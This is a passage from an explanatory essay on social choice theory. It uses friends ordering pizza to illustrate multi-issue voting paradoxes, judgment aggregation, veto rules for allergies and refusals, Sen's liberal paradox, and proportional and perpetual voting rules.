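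But suppose they like any two of these toppings together and can't stand all three:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th to 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | ham, pineapple | ham, anchovies | pineapple, anchovies | one topping | plain | all three |
| Bob | ham, anchovies | pineapple, anchovies | ham, pineapple | one topping | plain | all three |
| Charlie | pineapple, anchovies | ham, pineapple | ham, anchovies | one topping | plain | all three |

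If everyone votes for the toppings on their favourite pizza, the votes are the same as before, but the friends now get the pizza that each of them ranks last. The same would happen with 300 people if a hundred of them shared each ranking. The rankings are adapted from an example in *A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000).

The textbook chapter *Trouble in Direct Democracy* has a version in which three roommates vote on buying a grill, a foosball table and faster internet. They like all three ideas, so all three purchases pass, even though each roommate privately thinks they can't afford everything.

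### When one topping changes the value of another

Alice wants pineapple on a pizza with only ham, but not on one with ham and anchovies. A person's preferences are separable if whether they want a topping never depends on what else is on the pizza. Alice's preferences aren't separable, and she can't answer "yes, unless we're having anchovies" on a yes-or-no ballot.

It may not even be clear what an honest vote would be. Someone might love all three toppings together but otherwise prefer a plain pizza. They would want ham only if the pizza also had pineapple and anchovies, so how they should vote on ham depends on how they expect the other votes to go. In *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*, Lang and Xia (2016) call people optimistic if they vote for whatever is in their favourite combination, as the three friends did.

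Few of the possible rankings are separable. With two toppings there are four pizzas, and 8 of the 24 ways to rank them are separable. With three toppings, only 384 of 40,320 are. Real tastes aren't random, though, and many people like ham whatever else is on the pizza. Separability is least likely when the choices draw on a shared budget, as the roommates' purchases did.

If everyone's preferences are separable, the result can't be everybody's last choice. Each person's least favourite pizza is then the exact opposite of their favourite, so they would all have to lose every vote, which is impossible. But they can all still prefer the opposite of what they ordered. Suppose each friend gives 1 point to each topping they want and −3 to the one they don't, and values a pizza by adding up the points. The votes are again the same, and each friend wins two votes they care about a little but loses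 the one they care about most. The pizza with all three toppings is therefore worth −1 to each friend, while a plain pizza is worth 0.

Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, give a similar example with elections for sheriff, judge and fire chief. They also prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more toppings, any rule that decides each topping using only people's preferences about that topping will sometimes pick a pizza that everyone likes less than some other pizza, unless one person decides every topping. This is true even if the rule uses a different method for each topping and everyone's preferences are separable.

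With two toppings, separable preferences and an odd number of people, majority voting avoids the problem. The majorities that decide the two toppings must overlap, so at least one person gets exactly the pizza they wanted.

### The paradox of multiple elections

In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) studied how little support a winning combination can have. The paradox occurs when the combination that wins issue by issue gets the fewest votes as a combination, or ties for the fewest. The friends' pizza is an example, since it and four other combinations tie at zero votes.

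When 13 people vote on three toppings one at a time, they can end up with the only one of the eight possible combinations that was nobody's first choice. Suppose each two-topping pizza is the first choice of three people, each one-topping pizza is the first choice of one person, and one person wants a plain pizza. Each topping then passes by 7 votes to 6, so the group gets a pizza with all three.

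With four toppings, the result can be the opposite of the most popular order. Suppose that in a group of 11, two people want each of the four possible three-topping pizzas and the other three want a plain one. Every topping passes by 6 votes to 5, so the group orders all four, although nobody asked for that and more people asked for a plain pizza than for any other. *A strong paradox of multiple elections* (Scarsini, 1998) showed that the combinations closest to the winner can have no votes either.

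In November 1990, Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions. Brams and colleagues examined the ballots of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County and found that nobody had voted with the majority on all 28. There are about 268 million ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions, so this is not very surprising. Three propositions about borrowing money for the environment are better evidence that separate votes can produce a combination few people chose. The majority in the county approved two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6 percent of voters had chosen that combination, while 26 percent had voted for all three and 25 percent against all three. The ballots don't show how many people were unhappy with the result, since it could have been a popular second choice. Any group that votes separately on a list of proposals, including principles for an AI system, can get the same kind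 of result.

Brams and colleagues also show that a majority cycle is a special case of their paradox. On the Tuesday when the friends' preferences formed a cycle, we could have asked them whether they preferred anchovies to mushrooms, mushrooms to pepperoni, and pepperoni to anchovies. Alice would have answered yes, yes, no; Bob no, yes, yes; and Charlie yes, no, yes. A majority would have answered yes to each question, but nobody with a consistent ranking could answer yes to all three.

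### Voting on whole pizzas

The friends could avoid these problems by voting on complete pizzas, but ranking them all becomes impractical as the number of toppings grows. Each topping can be on or off, so *n* toppings make 2ⁿ pizzas. That is 8 pizzas with three toppings, 1,024 with ten and more than a million with twenty. Lang and Xia consider full rankings the best method for up to four or five yes-or-no issues, which means 16 or 32 combinations.

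It's much easier for people to name only their favourite. But 100 people choosing among 1,024 pizzas may all choose different ones. A shortlist would help, though it gives a lot of power to whoever writes it. Amendola and Settepanella (2018), in *Modularity and Optimality in Social Choice*, describe a model in which an authority can determine the result by deciding which elements to bundle. They consider this a greater power than choosing the order of the votes.

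Another shortcut is to ask each friend for their favourite pizza and assume that they like other pizzas less the more they differ from it. If the friends then choose the pizza with the fewest total differences from their favourites, they again get all three toppings.

With only eight pizzas, the friends can rank them all, and the rankings at least rule out the one they all hate. But among the two-topping pizzas, a majority prefers ham and pineapple to ham and anchovies, a majority prefers ham and anchovies to pineapple and anchovies, and a majority prefers pineapple and anchovies to ham and pineapple. This is another cycle, and the Borda count gives each of the three pizzas 18 points, so the friends still don't know which of the good pizzas to order.

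### Voting in sequence

Alternatively, the friends could vote on one topping, announce the result and then vote on the next. Suppose they start with ham, and everyone always votes to keep their favourite remaining pizza possible. Alice and Bob vote for ham, so it passes. Charlie's favourite pizza with ham is ham and pineapple, so he joins Alice in voting for pineapple. Everyone then votes against anchovies, and they order ham and pineapple.

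The last vote in a sequence is always between two complete pizzas. If people vote honestly at that point, a majority prefers the winner to at least one other pizza, so the winner can't be everyone's last choice. According to Lacy and Niou, letting people trade votes also prevents the group from choosing a pizza that everyone ranks last.

The drawback is agenda control, meaning that whoever sets the order of the votes can influence the result. With these rankings, Alice gets her favourite pizza if the friends vote on ham first, Bob gets his if they start with anchovies, and Charlie gets his if they start with pineapple. If everyone knows whether they want ham regardless of the other toppings, but their view of pineapple depends on whether there is ham, they should vote on ham first. When their view of each topping depends on the others, they have to guess in the early votes how the later ones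 will go.

Voters could avoid guessing if they knew each other's preferences and planned ahead, but this can make the result worse. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains* shows that the winner can then be near the bottom of everyone's ranking, and that changing the order of the votes can't always prevent it. Lang and Xia give a formula for how bad the result can get. With ten toppings and at least 201 people, the group can end up with a pizza that everyone ranks among the worst seven of the 1,024 possible pizzas. The theorists constructed this worst case on purpose, so we can learn little from it about how often such results occur.

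A contingent ballot lets people vote in sequence without meeting several times. Voters mark whether they want ham, whether they want pineapple if there is ham, and whether they want pineapple if there isn't. Three toppings require seven questions, but ten require 1,023.

### Voting on reasons

Groups sometimes vote on the reasons for a decision as well as on the decision itself. Suppose the friends agree that they should order from a new pizzeria if it is still open and delivers to their street, and not otherwise. They disagree about the facts:

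| | Is it open? | Does it deliver? | Should we order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | yes | no | no |
| Bob | no | yes | no |
| Charlie | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Most of the friends think the pizzeria is open, most think it delivers, and most think they shouldn't order. These majority views are inconsistent, even though each friend's own answers are consistent.

List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had found it in courts with several judges. In their example, three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant breached it, and their votes follow the same pattern as the friends'.

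List and Pettit also describe three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker thinks a different two of these conditions are met, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet when they vote on each condition separately, they accept every one by two votes to one, as happened with ham, pineapple and anchovies.

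List and Pettit proved that other ways of counting the votes run into the same trouble. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge two separate claims, and also judge whether both are true. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of individual judgments, as long as each person takes a side on every claim, doesn't contradict themselves and accepts whatever follows from their other judgments.
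- It treats people alike.
- It treats claims alike. If exactly the same people accept two claims, the group reaches the same verdict on both.
- The group's own judgments are as complete and consistent as each person's.

We can prove this for three people using the friends' table. Alice and Charlie accept that the pizzeria is open, Bob and Charlie accept that it delivers, and Alice and Bob accept that these aren't both true. Each claim has two supporters, so a rule that treats all people alike and all claims alike must accept all three or reject all three. It can't accept all three, because they can't all be true. If it rejects all three, it must accept that the pizzeria is open and delivers, because it rejects the claim that these aren't both true. But then it must accept that the pizzeria is open, which is one of the claims it rejected.

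The proof extends to larger groups if we add people in pairs, one who thinks the pizzeria is open and delivers, and one who thinks it is closed and doesn't deliver. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three claims, so all three still have equal support. This covers every odd-sized group, and we can cover the even-sized ones by starting with one such pair instead.

### Premises first or conclusion first

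The friends will order if they vote on the two reasons and let the decision follow, but not if they vote only on the decision. List and Pettit call the first approach premise-driven and the second conclusion-driven.

Voting on the premises gives the group a decision it can explain, which is important to a court or a promotions committee. But it can produce a decision that every member opposes, as it would if the three workers gave up their pay rise. People must also agree on which claims are the premises. Someone already certain that no pizza will arrive may reason in the opposite direction from the others and conclude that the pizzeria must be closed or doesn't deliver.

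If the group votes on the conclusion, its decision matches what most people think it should do, but it may be unable to give a reason for it. If someone asked the friends why they weren't ordering, they couldn't say that the pizzeria was closed or that it didn't deliver, because a majority rejects each explanation.

Which method is right more often depends on the facts. Suppose each friend has a two-in-three chance of being right about each question, and all their judgments are independent. If the pizzeria is open and delivers, they correctly order 55 percent of the time when they vote on the premises and 42 percent when they vote on the conclusion. If it is open but doesn't deliver, they correctly decide not to order 81 percent of the time when they vote on the premises and 87 percent when they vote on the conclusion. So voting on the premises is better if they mainly want to avoid missing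 out on a pizza, and voting on the conclusion is better if they mainly want to avoid paying for one that never comes.

List and Pettit discuss other ways to avoid inconsistency. The group could let one person decide, or it could accept a claim only with a large enough majority, which for three claims means more than two-thirds. With three friends, that majority has to be unanimous, and these three don't all agree on any claim. A third possibility resembles Black's result about mild and hot pizzas. Suppose an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority's judgments then match those of the person in the middle and are therefore consistent. The friends can't form such a line, but they might after talking. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, suggests that outside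 courts people mostly avoid these votes and talk until they reach some kind of agreement, and the friends could also phone the pizzeria for information.

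## Allergies, refusals and individual rights

Suppose Charlie says no to a prawn pizza. He may dislike prawns, keep kosher, or have a shellfish allergy. His ballot could rank prawn last in all three cases, but some of these reasons should count more than others. If he keeps kosher or has an allergy, the friends may also need to ask the pizzeria what is in the food before they order.

If Charlie dislikes prawns, he might put up with a bad dinner in return for something else. If he keeps kosher, he thinks it would be wrong for him to eat prawns even if he enjoyed them. If he has an allergy, prawns could put him in hospital whatever he wants or believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Arrow's theorem, Arrow held that preferences depend both on "tastes" in personal consumption and on socially directed "values". His framework combines both in a single ranking,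 so it can't treat a religious refusal differently from a dislike.

If the group orders prawn, Charlie doesn't eat, whether he is allergic to it or refuses it for religious reasons. The others can take his refusal seriously simply because he would go without food, even if they don't agree with his religion.

### Outweighing an objection or excluding the pizza

A group can represent Charlie's allergy as a very low utility. Say Charlie gives prawn −1,000 and plain 0, while everyone else likes prawn 10 points more than plain. If the group adds up the scores, it takes more than 100 other people to outweigh the allergy. Giving prawn an even lower score only raises that number. If the ballot limits the range of scores, far fewer people are enough, as happened to the person who objected to pepperoni in a group of eleven.

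The alternative is a constraint, which removes the prawn pizza before the friends count preferences, so no number of prawn lovers can outvote Charlie. This fits what most people think about a serious allergy, but it handles small risks badly. If every box carries a warning about traces of shellfish, a constraint against any risk leaves the friends with no pizza. With utilities, they can multiply the harm by its probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of −1,000 counts as only −0.001. To use a constraint, they have to decide how much risk is too much, which means weighing Charlie's safety against dinner after all.

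A group also has to decide whether to remove an unsafe pizza before or after counting the votes. Suppose one of the Math Club students is allergic to pepperoni. If the club strikes pepperoni from the ballots before the Borda count, ham wins, just as it did when the pizzeria ran out. If it counts the full ballots and takes the highest-scoring safe pizza, pineapple wins. Striking pepperoni first seems better, because the choice between ham and pineapple then doesn't depend on where people ranked a pizza the club can't order.

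### When anyone can block

The friends could respect every refusal by letting anyone block any pizza. Under this unanimity rule, the group can act only if everyone agrees. Arrow's theorem uses a different unanimity condition, which requires a group to follow any preference that everyone shares.

In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that only unanimity guarantees that a group's decisions won't harm an unwilling member. Under majority rule, the losers must accept harm they can't prevent or claim compensation for. Buchanan and Tullock point out that economists describe factory smoke the same way.

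People can consent to a decision they dislike if the others compensate them. Suppose Alice and Bob would each pay four dollars to have pepperoni instead of plain, and Charlie would pay five dollars to avoid it. If Alice and Bob each give him three dollars, all three come out ahead. If Charlie would pay ten dollars to avoid it, compensating him would take more than pepperoni is worth to them, so on this view they shouldn't order it. If he had a serious allergy, they probably couldn't agree on any price.

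But the rule protects people only against changes to the default, meaning whatever happens if they don't agree. Of the four pizzas that the friends scored, Alice and Bob like pepperoni best and plain least, and Charlie's ranking is the reverse. If they have a standing order for plain, Charlie can block any change, even though mushroom would give Alice and Bob three more points each and him only one fewer. If the standing order is pepperoni, Alice or Bob can block any change, and Charlie can't use his veto to get rid of it. The rule therefore helps whoever likes the default, who may not be the person with the allergy.

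If Alice blocks every pizza, the group defaults to having none, and Bob goes hungry without having consented to it. The political scientist Douglas Rae made a general argument of this kind in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), concluding that consensual decision is "logically unattainable".

The rule also rewards people for inventing objections. Charlie might be happy with pepperoni, but if he says he can't stand it, he may collect the six dollars. In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock explain that when a deal needs everyone's consent, each person can block the whole gain, so each has a reason to hide what they really want and bargain for a bigger share. The problem gets worse as the group grows. Their example is a zoning rule that lets 20 percent of property owners block an exception. Getting 80 percent to agree is much easier than getting everybody,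 because one stubborn owner can't block the exception. They conclude that people choosing a rule in advance might all agree to one that requires less than unanimity.

### A limited supply of vetoes

Moulin proposed a compromise in which larger groups can veto more. If there are *n* people and *m* alternatives, *x* people acting together can reject

*f*(*x*) = *mx*/*n* − 1, rounded up,

as *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) states it. More exactly, they can block a pizza if there are at least *m* − *f*(*x*) others that every one of them prefers to it. With three friends and four pizzas, one friend can reject one pizza and two friends can reject two. Charlie rejects pepperoni. Alice and Bob reject mushroom and plain, because they both prefer pepperoni and four-cheese to either. That leaves four-cheese, which also had the highest total score, although this method uses only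 rankings.

Moulin proved that at least one alternative always survives. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) mentions applications to siting wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel, where a small group might otherwise bear most of the burden.

Limited vetoes discourage people from inventing objections, since someone who rejects a pizza they could have eaten may have no veto left for one they hate. But they fail people with more than one genuine objection. If Charlie is allergic to two of the four pizzas, he can block only one by himself. With only three pizzas on the menu, the formula gives a single person no veto.

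A different problem arises when people find several pizzas equally bad. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, give an example that also applies to pizza. Alice accepts mushroom and pepperoni, Bob accepts mushroom and pineapple, and Charlie accepts pepperoni and pineapple. Nobody accepts anchovy. Each friend has one veto, and if each happens to use it on the other pizza they don't accept, only anchovy is left.

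Their solution gives more protection to people who accept more of the menu. Suppose everyone in a subgroup accepts at least a fraction *s* of the alternatives. If the subgroup makes up more than 1 − *s* of the whole group, at least one of its members must find the winner acceptable. When each friend accepts half the menu, any two of the three friends form a large enough subgroup, so anchovy can't win. Halpern and colleagues prove that a single rule gives this guarantee for every value of *s*. Ordinary approval voting gives it only to subgroups larger than 1/(1 + *s*) of the whole group. When *s* is one half, that means more than two-thirds, which requires all three friends.

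This gives people a reason to be flexible rather than to object. It seems fair if Charlie is merely fussy, but it gives him the least protection if allergies rule out most of the menu.

### Demanding tastes

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised the problem of fussy people in 1981, when he argued against trying to make everyone equally satisfied. He imagined someone who deliberately acquires a taste for plovers' eggs and old claret, and then needs more money than other people to be as happy as they are. It seems wrong to make the others pay for this. Similarly, if the friends always help whoever is worst off, as maximin does, Charlie could train himself to enjoy only truffle pizza and get it every time.

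G. A. Cohen, another philosopher, replied that it depends on whether people could have avoided their tastes. If mushrooms have disgusted Charlie since childhood, he is unlucky, much like someone with an allergy. This distinction is reasonable, but the friends would have to investigate how each of them acquired their tastes. It also fits religion badly, since Charlie may have chosen to keep kosher as an adult and wouldn't call it bad luck.

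T. M. Scanlon suggested looking at what a person needs instead of how strongly they want it. Someone might give up decent food to build a monument to their god, but that doesn't give other people as much reason to help with the monument as with the food. This seems the most useful approach to the pizza. Charlie needs a dinner he can eat, which is a good reason to rule out prawn, whether he avoids it because of an allergy or his religion. That need gives him no special claim to truffle, so once he can eat all the remaining pizzas, his preferences can count the same as everyone else's.

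### The last slice of anchovy

So far, Charlie has objected to food he would have to eat himself. People also have preferences about what others eat, and these preferences can make individual rights conflict with the unanimity condition. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the idea that if you want pink walls in your own home, society should let you have them even if a majority would prefer white. He then shows that even a very weak version of this idea conflicts with the unanimity condition.

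Suppose Charlie has gone home and one slice of anchovy pizza is left. Alice can eat it, Bob can eat it, or nobody can.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | nobody eats it | Alice eats it | Bob eats it |
| Bob | Alice eats it | Bob eats it | nobody eats it |

Alice disapproves of anchovies and would sooner swallow the slice herself than watch Bob enjoy it. Bob likes anchovies, but he would enjoy making Alice eat one even more. Now apply two principles:

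- Each person decides about their own eating. Alice prefers nobody eating the slice to eating it herself, so the group must rank "nobody" above "Alice". Bob prefers eating it to leaving it, so the group must rank "Bob" above "nobody".
- The group follows unanimous preferences. Both of them prefer Alice eating it to Bob eating it, so the group must rank "Alice" above "Bob".

"Alice" is therefore above "Bob", "Bob" is above "nobody", and "nobody" is above "Alice". This is a cycle, so whatever happens to the slice violates one of the principles.

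Sen's own story is about a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people called Prude and Lewd, whose preferences match Alice's and Bob's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice, the theorem is that no rule can work for every combination of individual preferences, avoid cycles, follow unanimous preferences and give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of alternatives each. It is harder to escape than Arrow's theorem in one respect, because it requires only that the group's preferences have no cycles, not that they form a full ranking.

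The general proof has three cases. If Alice and Bob both have the final say over the same pair, the rule fails when they disagree. If their pairs share one alternative, the argument about the slice applies. If their pairs share none, let Alice decide between *w* and *x*, and Bob between *y* and *z*. Suppose Alice ranks the four *z*, *w*, *x*, *y* and Bob ranks them *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*. Alice's right puts *w* above *x*, and Bob's puts *y* above *z*. They both prefer *x* to *y* and *z* to *w*, which completes the cycle.

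### Could Alice and Bob get round it?

*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that the two rights in Sen's story aren't independent, since only one person can read the book. The same is true when there is only one slice of pizza. But adding a second slice doesn't remove the paradox. Suppose Alice still cares most about Bob not eating, whether or not she eats, and Bob still cares most about Alice eating. If each decides for themselves, Alice leaves her slice and Bob eats his, even though both would have preferred that Alice ate and Bob didn't.

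They could agree that Alice will eat the one slice. But once Bob has handed it over, Alice would rather throw it away, which is the result Bob likes least. The deal works only if Alice gives up her right to change her mind. Some people will see nothing wrong with this, since she agreed to it. Others will find it strange to call her free if Bob can make sure she eats it.

Critics of Sen also object to describing a right as control over part of the group's ranking. On their view, Alice's right is that nobody may make her eat the slice, whatever the group ranks highest. This is closer to how people usually talk about rights, but it doesn't help with the conflict between Alice and Bob, who can still use their rights and end up with an outcome they both like less than another possible one.

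Another solution is to restrict the preferences the rule has to handle. If Alice and Bob each cared only about what they ate themselves, Bob would have the slice and neither would mind. Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on rules for combining preferences than on people learning to respect each other's personal choices. That is probably true of friends, but it gives them no rule for times when they are less tolerant.

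### Whose plate is it?

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from people's preferences, calls a preference "nosy" if it concerns what happens to others. One proposal is to leave such preferences out of the count. To see how much this matters, give Alice and Bob some numbers and two slices:

| | Neither eats | Only Alice eats | Only Bob eats | Both eat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, about her own eating | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
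| Alice, about Bob's eating | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Bob, about his own eating | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob, about Alice's eating | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total without nosy preferences | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If we count every preference, including nosy ones about what the other person eats, the best result is that Alice eats anchovies she doesn't want while Bob, who does want them, gets none. If we leave out the nosy preferences, that result becomes the worst, and the best is for only Bob to eat the anchovies.

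Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, derives a version of this proposal from a principle about rights. If two lotteries differ only in what happens to one person, the group must follow that person's preference. Mori assumes that the group and its members maximise expected utility, and that nobody cares how their own outcome is correlated with other people's. The group then can't care about these correlations either, so its utility is a sum of separate parts, one for each person's outcome, and each part must match what that person wants for themselves. The group must therefore maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities from their own outcomes, and people's feelings about others can affect only the weights.

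Mori also proposes a way to set the weights when everyone cares at least a little about everyone else. Suppose Alice values a point of her own enjoyment as much as four of Bob's, Bob values a point of hers as much as half a point of his own, and Charlie values a point of hers as much as four of Bob's. The group takes the geometric mean of 4, ½ and 4, which is 2, so Alice counts twice as much as Bob. This method uses comparisons that people already make when they help each other. But Alice also counts for more if she cares less about Bob or if Charlie likes her more.

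An older argument for discounting nosy preferences is that they lead to double counting. If Alice is glad when Bob enjoys his pizza, adding up all their preferences counts his enjoyment once for him and again for her, so popular people's enjoyment gets extra weight. Nosy preferences could also outweigh the rest, because in a group of a hundred, 99 other people can have opinions about each person's pizza. Mori cites a 2026 result by Eden and Piacquadio that, in their model, any measure of the group's welfare that rises with each person's total utility depends almost entirely on people's feelings about others.

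Discounting nosy preferences would also discount some that aren't meddling. The Stanford chapter's list of nosy preferences includes wanting others to be safe, to be treated fairly and to have their privacy protected. Alice and Bob also act on a preference about someone else's dinner when they give up prawns because of Charlie's allergy. A vegetarian who objects to Bob's ham is thinking about the pig, and calling that nosy assumes that the pig's interests don't count.

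John Stuart Mill's liberal principle offers a narrower test. As *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) states it, a change passes if the people in some group want it and it doesn't reduce the welfare of anyone outside that group. Alice therefore can't stop Bob from eating anchovies just because she disapproves, but Charlie could stop him from eating prawns if the fumes would set off Charlie's allergy. This seems about right for pizza, though the friends would need an idea of welfare separate from preference, and they might disagree about whether Alice's disgust at the smell is a harm or only an opinion.

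By the same reasoning, Charlie can waive his own protection. If he knows that a pizza may contain traces of shellfish and wants to risk it, the group should let him under Mori's principle, provided that the result doesn't affect anyone else's evening. His friends may still refuse, because they would have to take him to hospital.

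## Ordering several pizzas, taking turns and drawing lots

Much of the conflict described so far comes from ordering one pizza, once, for everybody. Groups can often avoid this conflict by ordering several pizzas, taking turns choosing over many dinners or drawing lots.

### Three pizzas for nine people

Suppose nine friends order three pizzas. Six of them approve only pepperoni, ham and sausage, and the other three approve only mushroom. If they order the three pizzas with the most approvals, they get pepperoni, ham and sausage, with six approvals each, and three people get no pizza they approve.

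*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2022) describes a different rule, proportional approval voting, which the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed in the 1890s. For each person, an order gets one point for the first pizza they approve, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. The order with the most points wins.

| Order | Approvals | Proportional score |
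|---|---|---|
| three meat pizzas | 18 | 6 × (1 + ½ + ⅓) = 11 |
| two meat pizzas and mushroom | 15 | 6 × (1 + ½) + 3 × 1 = 12 |

A third meat pizza would add 2 points, while a mushroom pizza would add 3. The winning order divides the food evenly. If each pizza has eight slices, the six meat eaters share 16 and the three mushroom eaters share 8, so everybody gets two and two-thirds slices. But the rule doesn't protect every minority. If seven friends wanted meat and two wanted mushroom, a third meat pizza would add 7/3 points and a mushroom pizza only 2, so the two would get no mushroom pizza.

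The all-meat order fails a condition called justified representation. If *n* people order *k* pizzas, and at least *n*/*k* of them all approve the same pizza, the condition requires that at least one of those people get a pizza they approve. With nine people and three pizzas, *n*/*k* is three.

Proportional approval voting always passes it. Suppose three people who all like mushroom got no pizza they like. Adding mushroom would gain at least 3 points, but the friends would have to remove another pizza. Removing a pizza loses a full point for each person who approves only that one, half a point for each person who approves one other, and so on. The losses from removing each of the three pizzas therefore add up to at most 6 points, one for each of the other six people. At least one of these losses is no more than 2 points, so swapping that pizza for mushroom would raise the score.

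Extended justified representation gives larger groups a claim to more pizzas. If six people agree on at least two pizzas, at least one of them must get two pizzas they approve. Proportional approval voting also meets this condition.

The core is stricter still, because it also covers groups whose members like different pizzas. An order is in the core if no group could spend its share of the budget, one pizza for every three people, on a different order that gives each member more pizzas they approve of. Researchers had wondered since 2017 whether such an order always exists. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) proves that it does and gives an efficient way to find one.

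In their proof, each person has an imaginary dollar. People pay towards the pizzas they approve on the order, and each keeps at least as much in reserve as they pay for any one pizza. No pizza may collect more than three dollars, and the people who approve a pizza that isn't on the order must have less than three dollars in reserve between them. If the order is pepperoni, ham and mushroom, each meat eater can pay a third of a dollar for each meat pizza and keep a third, while each mushroom eater pays half a dollar and keeps half. Pepperoni and ham then collect two dollars each, mushroom collects $1.50, and the six meat eaters, who also approve sausage, have two dollars in reserve between them.

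Suppose a group now wants to break away with a different order. Let each member pay the same as before for any pizza that stays, and an amount equal to their reserve for each new pizza they approve. Everyone in the group gets at least one more pizza they approve than before, so these payments total at least a dollar per person. But they total less than three dollars per pizza, so the group has fewer than three people per pizza and can't afford its order.

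Proportional approval voting sometimes picks an order outside the core. Peters, a co-author of Becker and Greger, had shown earlier that a group ordering eight pizzas or fewer can avoid this by breaking ties the right way. In *Approval-Based Apportionment*, Brill, Gölz and colleagues (2019) had also proved that a core order exists whenever the group can order the same pizza more than once. For example, if the six meat eaters approved only pepperoni, the friends could order two pepperoni pizzas and a mushroom.

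### How much variety?

Variety helps most when people can eat the pizza they like and leave the rest. It helps less if the friends are shortlisting three pizzas and will order only one. They might then prefer the three with the broadest support, as judges do when choosing finalists. If all nine friends are happy with cheese, they may not need variety.

An order can also be too varied. In an example adapted from Lackner and Skowron, 66 of 100 people approve the three meat pizzas, 33 approve mushroom and one approves anchovy. Choosing the three pizzas with the most approvals gives three meat pizzas, while proportional approval voting gives two meat pizzas and mushroom. A third rule, Chamberlin–Courant, maximises the number of people who get at least one pizza they approve. It gives one meat pizza, mushroom and anchovy, so 66 people share one pizza while one person has a whole pizza. This seems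 excessive if that person merely likes anchovy best, but reasonable if allergies rule out the other two.

The same rules work for things a group enjoys one after another. In *The Maximin Support Method* (2018), Sánchez-Fernández, Fernández García and colleagues imagine friends choosing a month's films all at once, so that a minority with different tastes gets a proportional share. This requires knowing in advance what everyone will want, but most groups decide one evening at a time.

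### Taking turns

In MacIver's thought experiment about nine friends, the five pizza lovers and four barbecue lovers get tired of voting and hold one vote to settle all future dinners. This doesn't change what they eat, because pizza would have won every time. The single vote matters much more in his other version, where the friends split four and four and the ninth keeps changing sides. The ninth friend's mood on one evening would then decide every dinner, and four people who might have won half the votes would never get their choice again.

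Saunders (2010) argues in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* that majority rule is easiest to defend when majorities shift, because people who lose one vote may win the next. Members of a permanent minority know before anyone votes that they will lose. Saunders compares voting in these conditions to settling a disagreement with a biased coin.

Majority rule still lets people get their way the most times in total. In Saunders's example, five people always disagree with three others over eight decisions. If the majority always wins, five people get their way eight times each, for a total of 40. If the two sides win in proportion to their numbers, five people get their way five times each and three people get their way three times each, for a total of 34. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) calls this kind of loss the utilitarian price of proportionality.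 The loss seems acceptable here, since under majority rule three people never get what they want.

Alternating between the two sides would give the smaller side too much influence, because three of the eight people would control half the decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) states the goal as giving a group with α percent of the voters control over α percent of the rounds.

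This goal conflicts with treating each evening fairly on its own. For the four barbecue lovers to get four dinners in nine, the group must overrule a five-to-four majority on four evenings. On those evenings some votes count for more than others, which violates May's anonymity condition. The rule can still treat people alike over time, because anyone with the same history of wins and losses would have the same say.

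Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, analyse several rules that do this. One of them, Perpetual Consensus, is easy to explain with chips. Everyone starts with one. At each dinner, the option whose supporters hold the most chips wins, and those supporters pay nine chips between them, in equal shares. Then everybody gets a new chip. People can go into debt, but their votes don't count until they have a positive number of chips again. For MacIver's nine friends, the rule works like this:

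| Dinner | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza lovers' chips | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Barbecue lovers' chips | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| They eat | pizza | barbecue | pizza | barbecue | pizza | barbecue | pizza | barbecue | pizza |

After nine dinners, the two sides again have five chips and four. Past losses count under this rule because people who lose save their chips for later. If everyone wants the same thing one evening, each person hands in one chip and gets one back, so that dinner doesn't affect later votes.

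A simpler rule gives each person a weight of 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the number of times they have already got their way. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer, 2025) uses the example of eight friends, five who want pizza and three who want curry. Under this rule they have pizza five times and curry three times in every eight dinners. But unanimous dinners now affect later ones. If MacIver's nine friends begin with nine dinners that everybody likes, everyone's weight falls to a tenth. Pizza then wins three times in a row before barbecue gets a turn, whereas without those dinners barbecue would have won the second vote. Basing the weights only on past losses doesn't solve the problem, because no such rule can always give groups their proportional share, as Lackner and Maly prove.

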